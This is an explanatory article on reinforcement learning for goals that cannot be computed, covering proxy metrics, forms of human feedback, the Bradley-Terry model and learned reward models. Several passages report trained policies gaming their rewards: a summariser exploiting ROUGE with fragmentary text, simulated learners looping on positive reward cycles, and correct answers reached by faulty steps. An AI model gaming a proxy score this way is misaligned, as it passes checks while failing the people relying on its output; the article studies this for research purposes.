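# Reinforcement learning when the goal cannot be measured: human feedback, learned supervisors and the limits of direct supervision

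## Goals that can be computed and goals that must be judged

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system, called the *agent*, learns by trial and error. The rule by which the agent chooses what to do is its *policy*. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network, a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable parameters called weights. The agent makes an *attempt*, which may be a game of chess, a few seconds of movement by a robot, or a written answer to a question, and receives a number for the result, called the *reward*. Training adjusts the weights so that the reward goes up on average. The agent doesn't need to be shown a correct attempt, but somebody has to say how good each of its attempts was.

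Developers of language models mostly use a family of methods called policy gradients. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of his online textbook, reduces the whole family to one line:

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \Psi \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights and $\Delta\theta$ for the change that one training step makes to them. $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the policy, with its present weights, takes action $a$ in situation $s$; for a language model, $s$ is the prompt and $a$ can be the whole answer. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the direction to move the weights to make this action more likely. $\Psi$ is a number for how good the action turned out to be. The step makes the action more likely if $\Psi$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. In the simplest version $\Psi$ is the reward,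 but more often it is the *advantage*, which is how much better the attempt did than the average one.

Suppose a model writes four answers to an arithmetic problem and only the first is right. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is 0.25, so $\Psi$ is 0.75 for the first answer and −0.25 for each of the others. The step raises the probability of the first answer and lowers the probability of the others. If all four answers were wrong, every $\Psi$ would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the problem.

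The score is therefore the only way the goal can influence the policy, and an attempt without a score contributes nothing to training. Training also requires many scores. In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained fairly small language models on 5,000 prompts with eight attempts at each, which required 40,000 scores for a single pass through the data. At five minutes per attempt, scoring them would take a person more than 3,000 hours.

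Some goals can be scored with a few lines of code. The rules of chess determine who has won, so a program can give 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. A robot arm that should reach a cup can receive the negative of the distance between its gripper and the cup, so its reward rises as the gripper gets closer. A language model that writes code can receive 1 when its code passes all its unit tests, which are short programs that run the code on chosen inputs and compare its output with the expected one. A reward that a program computes from the result is a *verifiable reward*. The overview *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* attributes much of the recent progress in reasoning models to such rewards. A fixed rule is harder to exploit than a learned scorer, so developers can train against it for longer, but the method works only for tasks with clear answers.

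Some checks need only the problem itself, while others require a known answer. The blog post *rethinking verifiability* distinguishes a coding task that comes with its own tests from a competition mathematics problem, which a program can mark only if it has the answer key. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei (2025) describes answer keys and test suites as work done in advance to make later checking easier. This depends on someone having already done the hard part, so it doesn't help with a question that nobody has answered yet.

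### Four obstacles to computing a score

People want many things from a language model that no available program can score. These are *judged goals*, meaning that someone or something has to look at the attempt and give a verdict. People often call all of these goals "unverifiable" or "subjective", which lumps together four largely unrelated obstacles.

Good prose is the clearest example of a goal that must be judged, because nobody has a formula for it. Readers can usually tell a good paragraph from a bad one in seconds, even if they can't state the rule they are applying. There are formulas for readability, such as Flesch Reading Ease, which uses the length of sentences and words. *LLM-ReSum* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 automatic metrics with human ratings of summaries and found that the Flesch score correlated negatively with the ratings on several dimensions of quality.

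Code can pass its tests even if no colleague can read it. The tests measure part of the goal well, but they don't cover readability or behaviour on inputs that nobody thought to test, so training on the test results puts no pressure on the model to preserve either. This problem is easy to overlook because the tests produce a number that is correct for what they cover.

Business strategies are hard to learn from because their results come late. Profit after five years can be measured, but an agent that waited five years for each $\Psi$ would make very few updates. That profit would also be weak evidence about the strategy, because a firm can follow only one strategy at a time and the market moves for other reasons. Wei gives the example of a novel diet ("Eat only bison and broccoli"), which anyone can propose in a moment but would take years to test on a population.

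A long proof in ordinary mathematical prose is either correct or incorrect, so the goal is not vague, and there is no later outcome to wait for. Experts who read the proof closely enough will generally agree on whether it is correct. But each reading may take them days, and training would require thousands of such readings. A proof assistant, a program that checks proofs written in a formal language, can do the checking instead, but someone must first translate the proof into that language. Essays can have the same problem on a smaller scale. Wei points out that checking every factual statement in an essay may take longer than writing it.

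Distinguishing these obstacles matters because they need different remedies. If no formula exists, the designer has to ask people for judgments or use a model trained on those judgments. If the formula leaves something out, the designer can keep the computed score and have someone judge the rest. If the outcome is delayed, the designer has to use a forecast instead, which introduces the forecaster's errors. If checking takes too many resources, the designer can make the checker faster or check only a sample.

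Real tasks seldom present just one of these difficulties. Suppose a simulated robot has to learn a backflip. The simulator records every joint angle, so an engineer could reward one full backward rotation followed by a landing on the feet. But a clumsy tumble that ends upright would also earn the reward, and each fix to the formula is likely to need another. A person can tell a good backflip from a tumble at once, so researchers in 2017 used human judgments of short clips to teach a simulated robot the movement.

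Like other prose, a summary seems to need judging, though a few of its properties can be computed. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), a study from OpenAI, defined a good summary of a Reddit post as one that conveys the post faithfully to a reader who sees nothing else. The researchers kept summaries under 48 tokens (words or pieces of words), a limit that a program can check. Faithfulness has no formula, and the researchers themselves agreed on the better of two summaries only about 73 per cent of the time. For a post that takes a minute to read, making that judgement is nearly the whole difficulty. For a summary of a long government report, a rater who wants to confirm each sentence also has to spend time finding its source in the report.

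All four obstacles apply to medical advice. An examiner can check a dose against a reference book, but a reward for the right dose leaves out most of what makes the advice good. No formula can determine whether the model should have asked about other drugs first. The patient's recovery comes later and has other causes, and a physician has to spend time judging many of the remaining points. For HealthBench, a test of medical conversations described in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, physicians therefore wrote a separate rubric (a list of weighted criteria) for each conversation.

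The difficulty in scoring a proof depends on what the designer chooses to reward. A program can instantly compare the final answer to a competition problem with the key, but a reward based only on that answer ignores the argument. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of written criteria for language models, discusses "spurious reasoning", in which a model reaches a correct answer by faulty steps. Rewarding the steps addresses this problem but requires reading them.

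### Putting a proxy in the goal's place

When a goal must be judged, an obvious workaround is to reward a *proxy*, something measurable that tends to go along with the goal. Summarisation has the longest record of this, because researchers had a convenient proxy in word-overlap metrics. These compare a new summary with a *reference*, typically one that a person wrote for the same text. ROUGE, the usual metric for summaries, is based on the share of the reference's wording that reappears in the new summary. ROUGE-1 counts single words, ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order, gaps allowed. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, instead measures how much of the new text's wording occurs in the reference, with a penalty for texts that are too short.

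Such a count can score a false sentence above a true one. Suppose the reference is "The minister resigned on Monday". The sentence "On Monday the minister had not resigned" contradicts it but contains all five of its words, so it scores 5/5 on the simplest version of ROUGE-1. "She quit her post at the start of the week" reports the same news but shares only the word "the", so it scores 1/5.

Most summaries are not written to fool the metric, so examples like this do not show that it fails in practice. But training a model to score well on the metric can produce summaries that fool it. Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, trained three versions of a network on news articles: one to imitate human summaries, one by reinforcement learning with ROUGE-L as the reward, and one by a mixture of the two. They had five people rate each model's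 summaries of 100 articles on scales from 1 to 10.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 38.30 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L as reward | 41.16 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Mixture | 39.87 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model with the highest ROUGE score wrote the least readable summaries, by a wide margin. One of them, about the racing driver Jenson Button, opens with a sound sentence and then breaks into fragments ("Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races. . The race."), yet it scored 50.00 on ROUGE-1. The imitation model's summary of the same article scored 41.58, although it consisted mostly of whole sentences. It did make a factual error, placing Button in Azerbaijan, where Formula One had yet to race. *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models* (2019) reports that summaries from a model trained on ROUGE-L also often began reasonably and soon ran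 into meaningless text. The model in the third row of the table, which combined the ROUGE reward with imitation to keep the language readable, was rated higher than the model trained on imitation alone, so ROUGE did carry some information about quality.

ROUGE did badly as a reward partly because researchers had spent years trusting it for a different job, comparing whole systems. It correlates well with human judgment at that level, where it is averaged over many summaries and the errors on single ones can cancel. But reinforcement learning needs a score for each attempt. In *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019) checked 2,500 individual summaries and found that ROUGE could hardly pick out the ones that people liked.

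The metric also becomes less informative as the policy improves. Stiennon and colleagues compared ROUGE with their labellers' choices between two summaries. When both summaries came from models trained by imitation, ROUGE agreed with the labellers about 57 per cent of the time. For summaries from their best model, which they had trained on human judgments, agreement fell to about 50 per cent, which is chance. They also tested what happened as they chose the highest-scoring summary from more candidates. Quality stopped rising sooner, and at a much lower level, under ROUGE than under a reward model, a network trained on people's choices. ROUGE also gives its maximum score to a copy of the reference, so a summary that is better than the reference has to score lower. This mattered in their experiment, because labellers preferred the summaries of a model with 1.3 billion weights to the human references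 61 per cent of the time.

Those experiments used models that are now several generations old, but later comparisons have mostly reached the same conclusion about word overlap as a measure. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025), a review of automatic metrics for text, finds that studies often report no correlation with human judgment or an inconsistent one. Nguyen and colleagues found a moderate correlation for ROUGE-L on one set of news summaries (0.55) and a clearly negative one for BLEU against the factual accuracy of summaries of scientific papers (−0.61). Most of the summaries they used came from older systems, and the scientific set covered only 17 papers, so the BLEU figure is uncertain. In their patent data, models that copied long phrases from the source got high ROUGE scores but low marks for clarity, which is a plausible explanation for the mismatch.

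Other recent results favour the metrics. *BenGER* (2026), a test of language models on German legal problems, compared three word-overlap metrics with the grades that human markers gave to 45 solutions. Each metric had a correlation of about 0.7 with the grades. Some of this agreement arose because the markers and the metrics used the same reference solution. The graded solutions also did not come from a policy trained to maximise word overlap.

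Chang and colleagues used BLEU as the reward for training models to follow general instructions, and their result is the most serious challenge to the lesson of 2017. Given two answers, BLEU with five references written by strong language models picked the one people preferred 74.2 per cent of the time, compared with 76.7 per cent for a good reward model and 65.1 per cent for a rule that always picks the longer answer. Training with BLEU raised a 7-billion-weight model's average score on four benchmarks from 34.3 to 44.6, and training with the reward model raised it to 45.9. Random rewards raised it only to 35.3, so not just any reward would have worked. The text did not degrade as it had in 2017.

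The evidence is limited because an AI model marked the benchmarks and the human check covered only 120 pairs of answers, with two of the paper's co-authors as raters. They found the BLEU-trained answers at least as good in 67.5 and 52.5 per cent of cases. The training run was also short, and BLEU was a poor measure of mathematical reasoning. Most importantly, BLEU depends on good references. With a single reference from a very weak model, its agreement with people dropped to 60.9 per cent, below that of the rule that picks the longer answer. Word overlap can therefore work as a reward if someone supplies good reference answers and the policy starts out fluent. Most of the judging then goes into producing the references, and their quality still limits how good the policy can become.

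### Wei's verifier's law

Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI on a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is". He predicts that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify. He calls a task verifiable when everyone agrees on what a good solution is, a check takes a few seconds, many checks can run at once, the result of a check closely tracks the solution's quality, and the check can rank solutions by how good they are. Under these conditions, a network can take many gradient steps and learn a lot from each. His example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that improves solutions by repeatedly guessing and checking. It suits problems such as finding the smallest hexagon into which eleven unit hexagons fit.

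Wei's claim fits the record well as a rule of thumb. Chen and colleagues likewise describe verifiable rewards as effective in mathematics and coding, with a "verification gap" in open-ended tasks. But the claim is less exact than the word "law" suggests. Wei supports it by observing that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them so far, but he also remarks that a hard-to-verify benchmark would struggle to become popular. Existing benchmarks therefore include few hard-to-verify tasks and cannot show how much worse training does on them. Wei also gives no scale for verifiability, so the proportionality is not literal.

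A measure can also have some of the five properties without the others. ROUGE takes a fraction of a second, runs on any number of summaries at once and gives a graded score, but the summaries in the 2017 experiment still got worse because the score did not track quality closely enough. If the goal is only to pass unit tests, the tests can have all five properties, and the code can still be unreadable. The law concerns how easily training can raise a verified score, not whether the score represents the goal. For judged goals, the second question is usually harder.

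Verifiability can also change, as the answer keys show, but the law does not establish how far it can be extended to goals that have no key. A neural network that has learned to imitate human verdicts can provide speed, parallel checking and graded scores for almost any goal. Agreement on what is good and closeness to real quality depend primarily on the people who gave those verdicts and on how much the network can learn from each one.

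## What a human judgment tells the learner

Someone has to choose the form of human feedback before a network can learn from it. A person can score an attempt, pick the better of two, correct part of one, comment on it in words or demonstrate the task. These forms differ in how precisely they specify what the person wants and in how much skill they require from the person.

A *numerical score* for a single attempt requires the least skill to give. In *TAMER* ("Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement"), Knox and Stone (2008) trained an agent to play Tetris using only scores that a person gave while watching it play. The trainer signalled approval or disapproval of the agent's moves, and each signal became a number. A program used these numbers to learn a function $\hat H(s,a)$ that predicts the trainer's score for action $a$ in situation $s$. The agent then took the action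 with the highest predicted score. Unlike most reinforcement learning agents, it did not add up the scores it could expect later in the game. This makes sense if the trainer has considered where a move leads before approving of it.

On average, the human-trained Tetris agent cleared more than 50 lines by its third game, learning about ten times faster than the best self-taught programs. The instructions accompanying *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) gave trainers about ten minutes to practice and fifteen to train the agent. However, in the comparison in *Training a Tetris Agent via Interactive Shaping* (Knox and Stone, 2010), self-taught programs reached far higher scores after 1,500 to 5,000 games.

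Scoring takes little effort, but the trainer has to use a consistent scale, and live scores arrive late. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) reports a typical delay of 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. Because of this delay, TAMER has to divide each score among several recent actions when the agent acts quickly.

The other forms are easiest to compare on a single task. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) uses the example of a robot that has to cross a room with a rug in the way. The robot doesn't know how much the person cares about keeping off the rug, keeping it clean and reaching the goal.

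With a *comparison*, the person watches two attempts and picks the better one. If both paths reach the goal but only one crosses the rug, picking the other shows that the robot should keep off the rug, but not whether the goal matters. The person has to watch two attempts to give this one piece of information, but doesn't need a rating scale.

With a *demonstration*, the person performs the task. A person who goes round the rug to the goal judges that path better than every other available path, including those that graze the rug or stop short of the goal. One demonstration therefore rules out many more possible rewards than one comparison. But the person has to be able to do the task, and most people can't do a backflip, for example. *Deep TAMER* (2017) recommends live scores for tasks that people find difficult or impossible to demonstrate.

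A person gives a *correction* by changing part of an attempt, for instance by pushing a robot's arm aside. *Interactive Learning with Corrective Feedback for Policies based on Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes a simpler form, in which the teacher only indicates whether the learner should have done more or less of something, such as steering. Unlike a low score, a correction shows the direction of improvement, but the person has to know that direction and notice the error in time.

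A *comment in words*, such as "avoid the rug", can convey a rule that covers rooms the robot has never seen. A person can give the comment in a few seconds, but the learner has the harder task of working out which behaviour the words describe.

### The Bradley-Terry model

A comparison produces a choice, but policy gradients need a number. The usual way to get from one to the other is a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every attempt a hidden positive strength $w$ and assumes that people choose each attempt in proportion to its strength:

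$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{w_A}{w_A + w_B}$$

An attempt with three times the strength of its rival wins three comparisons out of four. Strengths have to be positive, while rewards can be any number, so the model sets $w = e^{r}$, where $r$ is the reward. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{r_A}$ then gives

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B)$$

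Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. If the rewards are equal, people choose A half the time. A difference of 1 in A's favour raises that to 73 per cent, a difference of 2 to 88 per cent and a difference of 3 to 95 per cent.

The model places all attempts on a single line from worse to better, which leads to predictions that data can contradict. If people prefer A to B 73 per cent of the time and B to C 73 per cent of the time, each difference is 1, so A and C differ by 2 and people should prefer A to C 88 per cent of the time.

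Only differences between rewards affect the probabilities. If a designer adds a constant $c$ to every reward, each term in the fraction is multiplied by $e^{c}$, which cancels. Rewards of 3 and 2 give the same choice probabilities as rewards of 103 and 102, so no number of comparisons can show that an attempt is good in absolute terms. This usually does no harm in training, because the advantage subtracts the average reward, which removes the constant. But raters of language models normally compare two answers to the same prompt, so the constant can differ between prompts, and scores of 5 for a poem and 3 for a medical answer do not show that the poem is better.

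The designer estimates the rewards by finding the values that make the observed choices most probable. This means minimising the *loss* $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$, averaged over all comparisons. The loss is 0.31 when the chosen attempt's reward is higher by 1 and 1.31 when it is lower by 1. If 73 of 100 raters choose A, the best estimate of the difference is about 1. If all 100 choose A, no finite estimate is best, because a larger difference always fits better. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) adds a penalty on large rewards to its analysis for this reason.

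The estimated size of an improvement depends on how consistently people choose it, which may have little to do with how much it matters. Suppose every rater prefers the answer with one fewer spelling mistake, but in another comparison a third of raters miss a dangerous error in the recommended dose. The reward model will assign a larger reward difference to the spelling mistake than to the dosing error.

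### Feedback as a choice between options

The Bradley-Terry model covers a choice between two attempts that the person can see. Jeon and colleagues extend it to the other forms of feedback by treating each as a choice from a set of options, even when nobody has listed the options. Their account needs the set of options $\mathcal{C}$ and a *grounding function* $\psi$, which translates each option into behaviour by the robot. In its simpler version, the probability that the person picks option $c$ is

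$$P(c \mid r, \mathcal{C}) = \frac{e^{\beta\, r(\psi(c))}}{\sum_{c' \in \mathcal{C}} e^{\beta\, r(\psi(c'))}}$$

The number $\beta$ represents how reliably the person picks the best option. At $\beta = 0$ the person chooses at random, and when $\beta$ is large the person almost always chooses the option with the highest reward. With two attempts and $\beta = 1$, the formula is the Bradley-Terry model again.

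| Feedback | Options the person chose from | What the choice stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two attempts shown | The chosen attempt |
| Demonstration | Every path the person could have taken | The path taken |
| Correction | Every push the person could have given | The robot's path, smoothly bent by the push |
| Comment | Every instruction the person could have given | Any path that fits the words |
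| Reward or punishment | Reward, punishment | The robot's path for a reward, the path the person expected for a punishment |
| Switching off | Switch off, do nothing | Stopping here, or carrying on as planned |

The last row shows what the account adds. A person who switches off a robot could have done nothing instead, so the robot can infer that stopping was better than whatever it was about to do. Switching it off therefore ends the attempt and also provides a comparison between two paths, which the robot can learn from in the same way.

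The options a person did not choose also help a robot interpret comments. A robot could obey the instruction "Do not go into the water" by standing still, but a person who wanted that would probably have said "Stand still". By comparing the instruction with its alternatives, the robot can work out that it should reach the goal without entering the water.

Because every form of feedback now supplies a probability, a learner can combine different forms by multiplying their probabilities, provided that the pieces of feedback are independent once the reward is known. It can also calculate which form to ask for next. In the simulated environments that Jeon and colleagues tested, demonstrations were the most informative while the robot knew little about the reward, and comparisons were better later for refining its estimate.

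The weak point is the list of options, which the designer often has to guess. A robot may assume its owner walked round the table because the direct way was worse, when the owner didn't know the direct way was open. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong list of options can lead to a wrong reward, and warn that a robot with a wrong model of the person may infer a worse reward than a designer could have written by hand.

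### Scores that change with the learner

All these methods assume that the person has a fixed reward in mind and that feedback measures it, with some noise. The assumption is less plausible in live teaching, where a piano teacher, for example, may praise a beginner for a performance that would disappoint her from an advanced pupil.

MacGlashan and colleagues tested whether people treat an artificial learner this way. They asked online participants to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing forbidden squares. Participants learned at the start that their dog was "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and they watched it behave accordingly for two rounds. In the third round, every dog took the "alright" route, which avoided the forbidden squares but wasn't the shortest. Participants scored each step from −50 (a mild electric shock) to 50 (treats).

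The first step of the third round was identical for all the dogs, but its average score was +9.8 for dogs that had previously been bad, −18.3 for those that had been alright and −10.8 for those that had been good. The same action in the same place received praise or punishment depending on what the learner had done before. A program that treated these scores as measurements of one fixed reward would be averaging numbers with different meanings.

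MacGlashan and colleagues suggest that human feedback resembles the advantage, which is how much better or worse an action is than the learner's usual behaviour. Suppose three actions are worth 0, 5 and 10. The middle action has an advantage of about +5 when the learner nearly always takes the worst one, but about −5 once the learner has mastered the best one, although its value hasn't changed. An action that the learner already takes every time has an advantage of zero, which fits earlier observations that trainers give less feedback as learning proceeds.

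Their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), therefore uses the trainer's score directly as $\Psi$ in the policy-gradient formula. With it, a small wheeled robot learned five behaviours from camera images. TAMER, by contrast, depends on the trainer continuing to give a good action the same score. If the trainer stops praising an action the agent has mastered, TAMER can unlearn it, and MacGlashan and colleagues give an example with their robot. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extended COACH to deep neural networks and tested it in Minecraft, where the agent learned from raw images and human feedback alone.

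The dog experiment supports the general idea better than the exact formula. A dog that was already alright had not changed its behaviour, so its advantage was about zero, yet participants punished it. The formula also predicts the harshest scores for the dog that had been good and then got worse. That dog's average score was slightly milder than the alright dog's, though the difference was not statistically significant. Perhaps participants also punished a lack of progress.

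People may also give scores without intending the learner to maximise them. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two ways a dog can interpret a biscuit. It can treat the biscuit as a benefit and look for ways to get more, or take it as a sign that its last action was correct.

The difference matters when a task has several steps. Suppose an owner wants a dog to walk along a path into the house, and gives +1 for each step forward and −0.5 for each step back. A dog that treats these numbers as signs of which steps are right will walk to the house, but one that maximises their total will step forward and back for ever, gaining 0.5 each time, and never go in. Researchers call such a loop a *positive reward cycle*. An owner who expected the dog to maximise the total would avoid creating one.

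In the first experiment, 36 of 39 participants created at least one such cycle. Many rewarded any step that kept the dog on the path, even a step in the wrong direction. In a later experiment, participants taught a dog that the researchers had programmed to improve over time. After the dog had done the task perfectly for seven simulated days, participants still rewarded the steps along the way, but less than before.

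The final experiments used learners that responded to the feedback. In one, 180 participants each trained a virtual dog that ran one of six algorithms. Four of the algorithms maximised the scores and two treated them as signs of what was correct. Participants could teach all the dogs to stay on the path, but they could teach the whole task only to the dogs that treated scores as signs, because the others exploited the rewards along the path instead of entering the house. Participants did not reduce those rewards, although doing so would have solved the problem. Ho and colleagues found a similar pattern when the learners were shown as children.

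People seem to judge how punishment will affect others by what it communicates. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021), in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, found that people expect a harmless punishment to work as well as a harmful one if it conveys the same message.

These were small artificial tasks, and a language model's rater scores finished answers rather than teaching the model step by step. Reward cycles are less of a concern when the whole answer receives one score. Shifting standards remain a concern, since a rater who has just read ten poor answers may score the eleventh generously. Comparisons reduce this problem because the rater judges each answer against another one, regardless of the learner's earlier performance, but two raters may still choose differently.

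### When raters disagree

Raters often disagree. For InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained in 2022 to follow instructions, labellers selected using a screening test agreed with one another 72.6 per cent of the time, and a separate group that had not taken the test agreed 77.3 per cent of the time. Researchers in the summarisation study by Stiennon and colleagues agreed with one another about as often. Two people choosing at random between two options would agree half the time, so these rates are roughly midway between chance and perfect agreement.

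An agreement rate doesn't show why people disagree. Suppose all raters want the same thing but make mistakes, so that each picks the better answer, A, over B 84 per cent of the time. Two raters will then agree in about 73 per cent of cases ($0.84^2 + 0.16^2 \approx 0.73$). Two raters picked at random will agree just as often if nobody makes mistakes but 84 per cent of raters always want A and the rest always want B. The Bradley-Terry model puts A's reward about 1.7 above B's in both cases. To separate error from real disagreement, the designer could ask the same people again, because people who make random mistakes will sometimes change their answers.

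Siththaranjan and colleagues use *hidden context* to mean anything that influences a judgment but is missing from the learner's data, such as the rater's identity, mood or instructions. If hidden context acts like noise with the same distribution for every answer, the learned rewards still rank the answers by their average value to people, given enough comparisons. The ranking can be wrong when some answers matter far more to some people than to others.

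Their example is an AI assistant that advises American students on university admissions. It can mention the Pell Grant, which helps students from low-income families pay for university. Suppose 80 per cent of the users who give feedback come from high-income families and find the information a slight nuisance, worth −1 to them. The other 20 per cent need it to afford university, so it is worth +10 to them. The average value of mentioning the grant is then $0.2 \times 10 - 0.8 \times 1 = 1.2$, so including it is better on average. But users prefer the answer without it in 80 per cent of the comparisons, so the learned reward is about 1.4 higher for an answer that omits the grant. A policy that maximises this reward will omit it for everyone.

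More data would not help, because every low-income student would make the same choice in every comparison even if the grant were worth +1,000 to them. More generally, Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when context is hidden, no method that learns only from comparisons can always recover the ranking by average value, even from unlimited data.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry rewards rank answers by their *Borda count*, a score that some elections use to choose between candidates. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that people prefer it to another answer. This result holds if the data are unlimited, every pair is equally likely to come up and the network can represent any reward. The Borda count always favours the majority's choice when there are two answers, but it may not when there are three or more.

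Suppose the assistant can describe merit awards, give an overview of all financial aid or describe only the Pell Grant. High-income students, now 60 per cent of the raters, rank the merit awards first, the overview second and the Pell Grant last. Low-income students, the other 40 per cent, rank the overview first, the Pell Grant second and the merit awards last. For each answer, the table gives the average over the other two.

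| Answer | Borda count, honest choices | Borda count if high-income students misreport |
|---|---|---|
| Merit awards | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Overview of all aid | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Pell Grant only | 0.20 | 0.50 |

When raters choose honestly, the overview wins because everyone prefers it to the grant-only answer, even though 60 per cent of raters would rather read about merit awards. The merit awards answer would win if the grant-only answer were not in the data. The reward for an answer can therefore depend on which other answers the designer happened to include.

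The last column shows that if high-income students pretend to like the overview least, their favourite ranks first. Voting theorists have long known that the Borda count can reward such dishonesty, and learning from comparisons has the same weakness. A contractor who compares answers for an hourly wage has little reason to lie, but a company or political group that can submit feedback to a public chatbot may have more.

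Rewards should not necessarily follow the average value. A designer could ask people to rate how much each answer matters to them, but people can exaggerate their ratings. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that giving full weight to the most extreme preferences could also be dangerous. The Borda count tends to reduce the influence of such preferences, which harms the low-income students in this example but could protect everyone else from a small group of fanatics.

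Siththaranjan and colleagues propose *distributional preference learning*, which estimates a range of possible rewards for each answer instead of a single number. Answers that people disagree about get a wide range. The researchers tested the method on a public set of comparisons of chatbot responses. Raters had judged half of the pairs by which response was more helpful and the other half by which was less harmful, but the networks did not receive the criterion used for each pair.

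The team then gave the networks pairs of responses, one safe and one harmful, to *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. A network that gave a single reward preferred the harmful response for 25.1 per cent of the prompts. One version of the new method reduced this to 13.4 per cent when the team ranked responses by the low end of their reward range, though accuracy on ordinary questions fell slightly, from 68.2 to 66.2 per cent. The benefit came from the cautious ranking, because without it the same network preferred the harmful response for 32.1 per cent of the prompts, more than the single-reward network did. The networks only ranked ready-made responses, so the experiment did not show how a chatbot would behave after training on the cautious scores.

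## The reward model, a supervisor trained on human judgments

COACH learns only while a trainer is giving feedback. That is manageable for a small wheeled robot, but a network that learns an Atari game from screen images may need thousands of hours of play, and nobody can score all of that. The usual solution is to train a reward model on a limited number of human judgments and let it score everything else. The amount of human work then depends on how many judgments the reward model needs to learn the goal, not on how many attempts the policy needs to learn the behaviour.

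TAMER already predicted its trainer's scores, but on tasks an agent could learn quickly. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind applied the idea to deep neural networks and much harder tasks. Most later work on reward models follows the paper's design.

### Learning from pairs of clips

The 2017 system trains a policy and a reward model together. The policy acts in a game or a simulator, and a policy-gradient algorithm adjusts it to increase the reward that the reward model predicts. The system shows a person pairs of short clips of the policy's behaviour and keeps retraining the reward model on the comparisons collected so far. These processes run asynchronously, so people judge the policy while it is still improving, and its reward changes as they make more comparisons.

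The clips last between one and two seconds. The person picks the better one, calls a tie or clicks "can't tell". Each judgment takes three to five seconds on average. Contractors made most of the judgments after reading a short description of the task, and those who judged Atari games first played the game for five minutes. The instructions were to judge only what happened in the clip and to ignore how the agent got into that situation.

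The reward model assigns a reward $\hat r(o_t,a_t)$ to each moment $t$, based on what the agent observed ($o_t$) and did ($a_t$). The score of a clip is the sum over its moments, $R = \sum_t \hat r(o_t,a_t)$. The Bradley-Terry model turns the scores of clips A and B into a predicted probability $\hat P$ that the person prefers A. Training then minimises the *cross-entropy* between the predictions and the actual choices:

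$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{\text{pairs}} \Big[\mu_A \log \hat P(A \text{ preferred}) + \mu_B \log \hat P(B \text{ preferred})\Big]$$

If the person picked A, $\mu_A$ is 1 and $\mu_B$ is 0. For a tie, both are 0.5. The system discards pairs marked "can't tell". The loss for a tie is 0.69 if the two clips have equal scores and 0.81 if their scores differ by 1, so training on ties brings the scores closer together.

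The person never indicates which moment made a clip better, so the network has to work this out from many pairs. If the person tends to prefer clips in which the robot stands upright, whatever else happens in them, the network fits those choices best by assigning more reward to upright moments. Christiano and colleagues also tried comparing single moments instead of clips on the robot tasks, and found that they would have needed many more comparisons to get the same result.

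People sometimes press the wrong key, even when one clip is obviously better. The team therefore assumed that 10 per cent of answers are random, so the predicted probability of either choice never falls below 5 per cent. One slip can then add at most about 3 to the loss, however far apart the scores are. Without this limit, a few slips could distort the rewards.

The reward model is an *ensemble* of three networks. Each network learns from its own random sample of the comparisons, and the system puts their rewards on the same scale and averages them. The system also uses the ensemble to choose which pairs of clips to show the person. It draws ten times as many pairs as it needs and selects those on which the three predictions vary most. If the networks give probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 that A wins, the person's answer will correct at least one of them. If all three give 0.5, the system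 skips the pair. This is reasonable if the clips are equally good, but it misses a useful comparison if the networks all lack the data to judge the pair. Christiano and colleagues call this way of choosing pairs a crude approximation, and in some tasks it did worse than choosing them at random.

### Robots, Atari games and a backflip

The team first used tasks with a known reward so that they could measure success. They hid this reward from the learner and covered the score on the Atari screen with a black rectangle. The simulations normally end when a robot falls over, which reveals part of the goal, so the team removed this early ending. They then taught three behaviours that had no ready-made reward.

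| Task | Comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robot tasks | 700 per task | Close to training on the true reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 per game | Substantial learning in most games, with large differences between them |
| Backflip by a one-legged robot | 900 | Repeated backflips, landing upright |
| Two-legged robot moving on one leg | 800 | Learned the movement |
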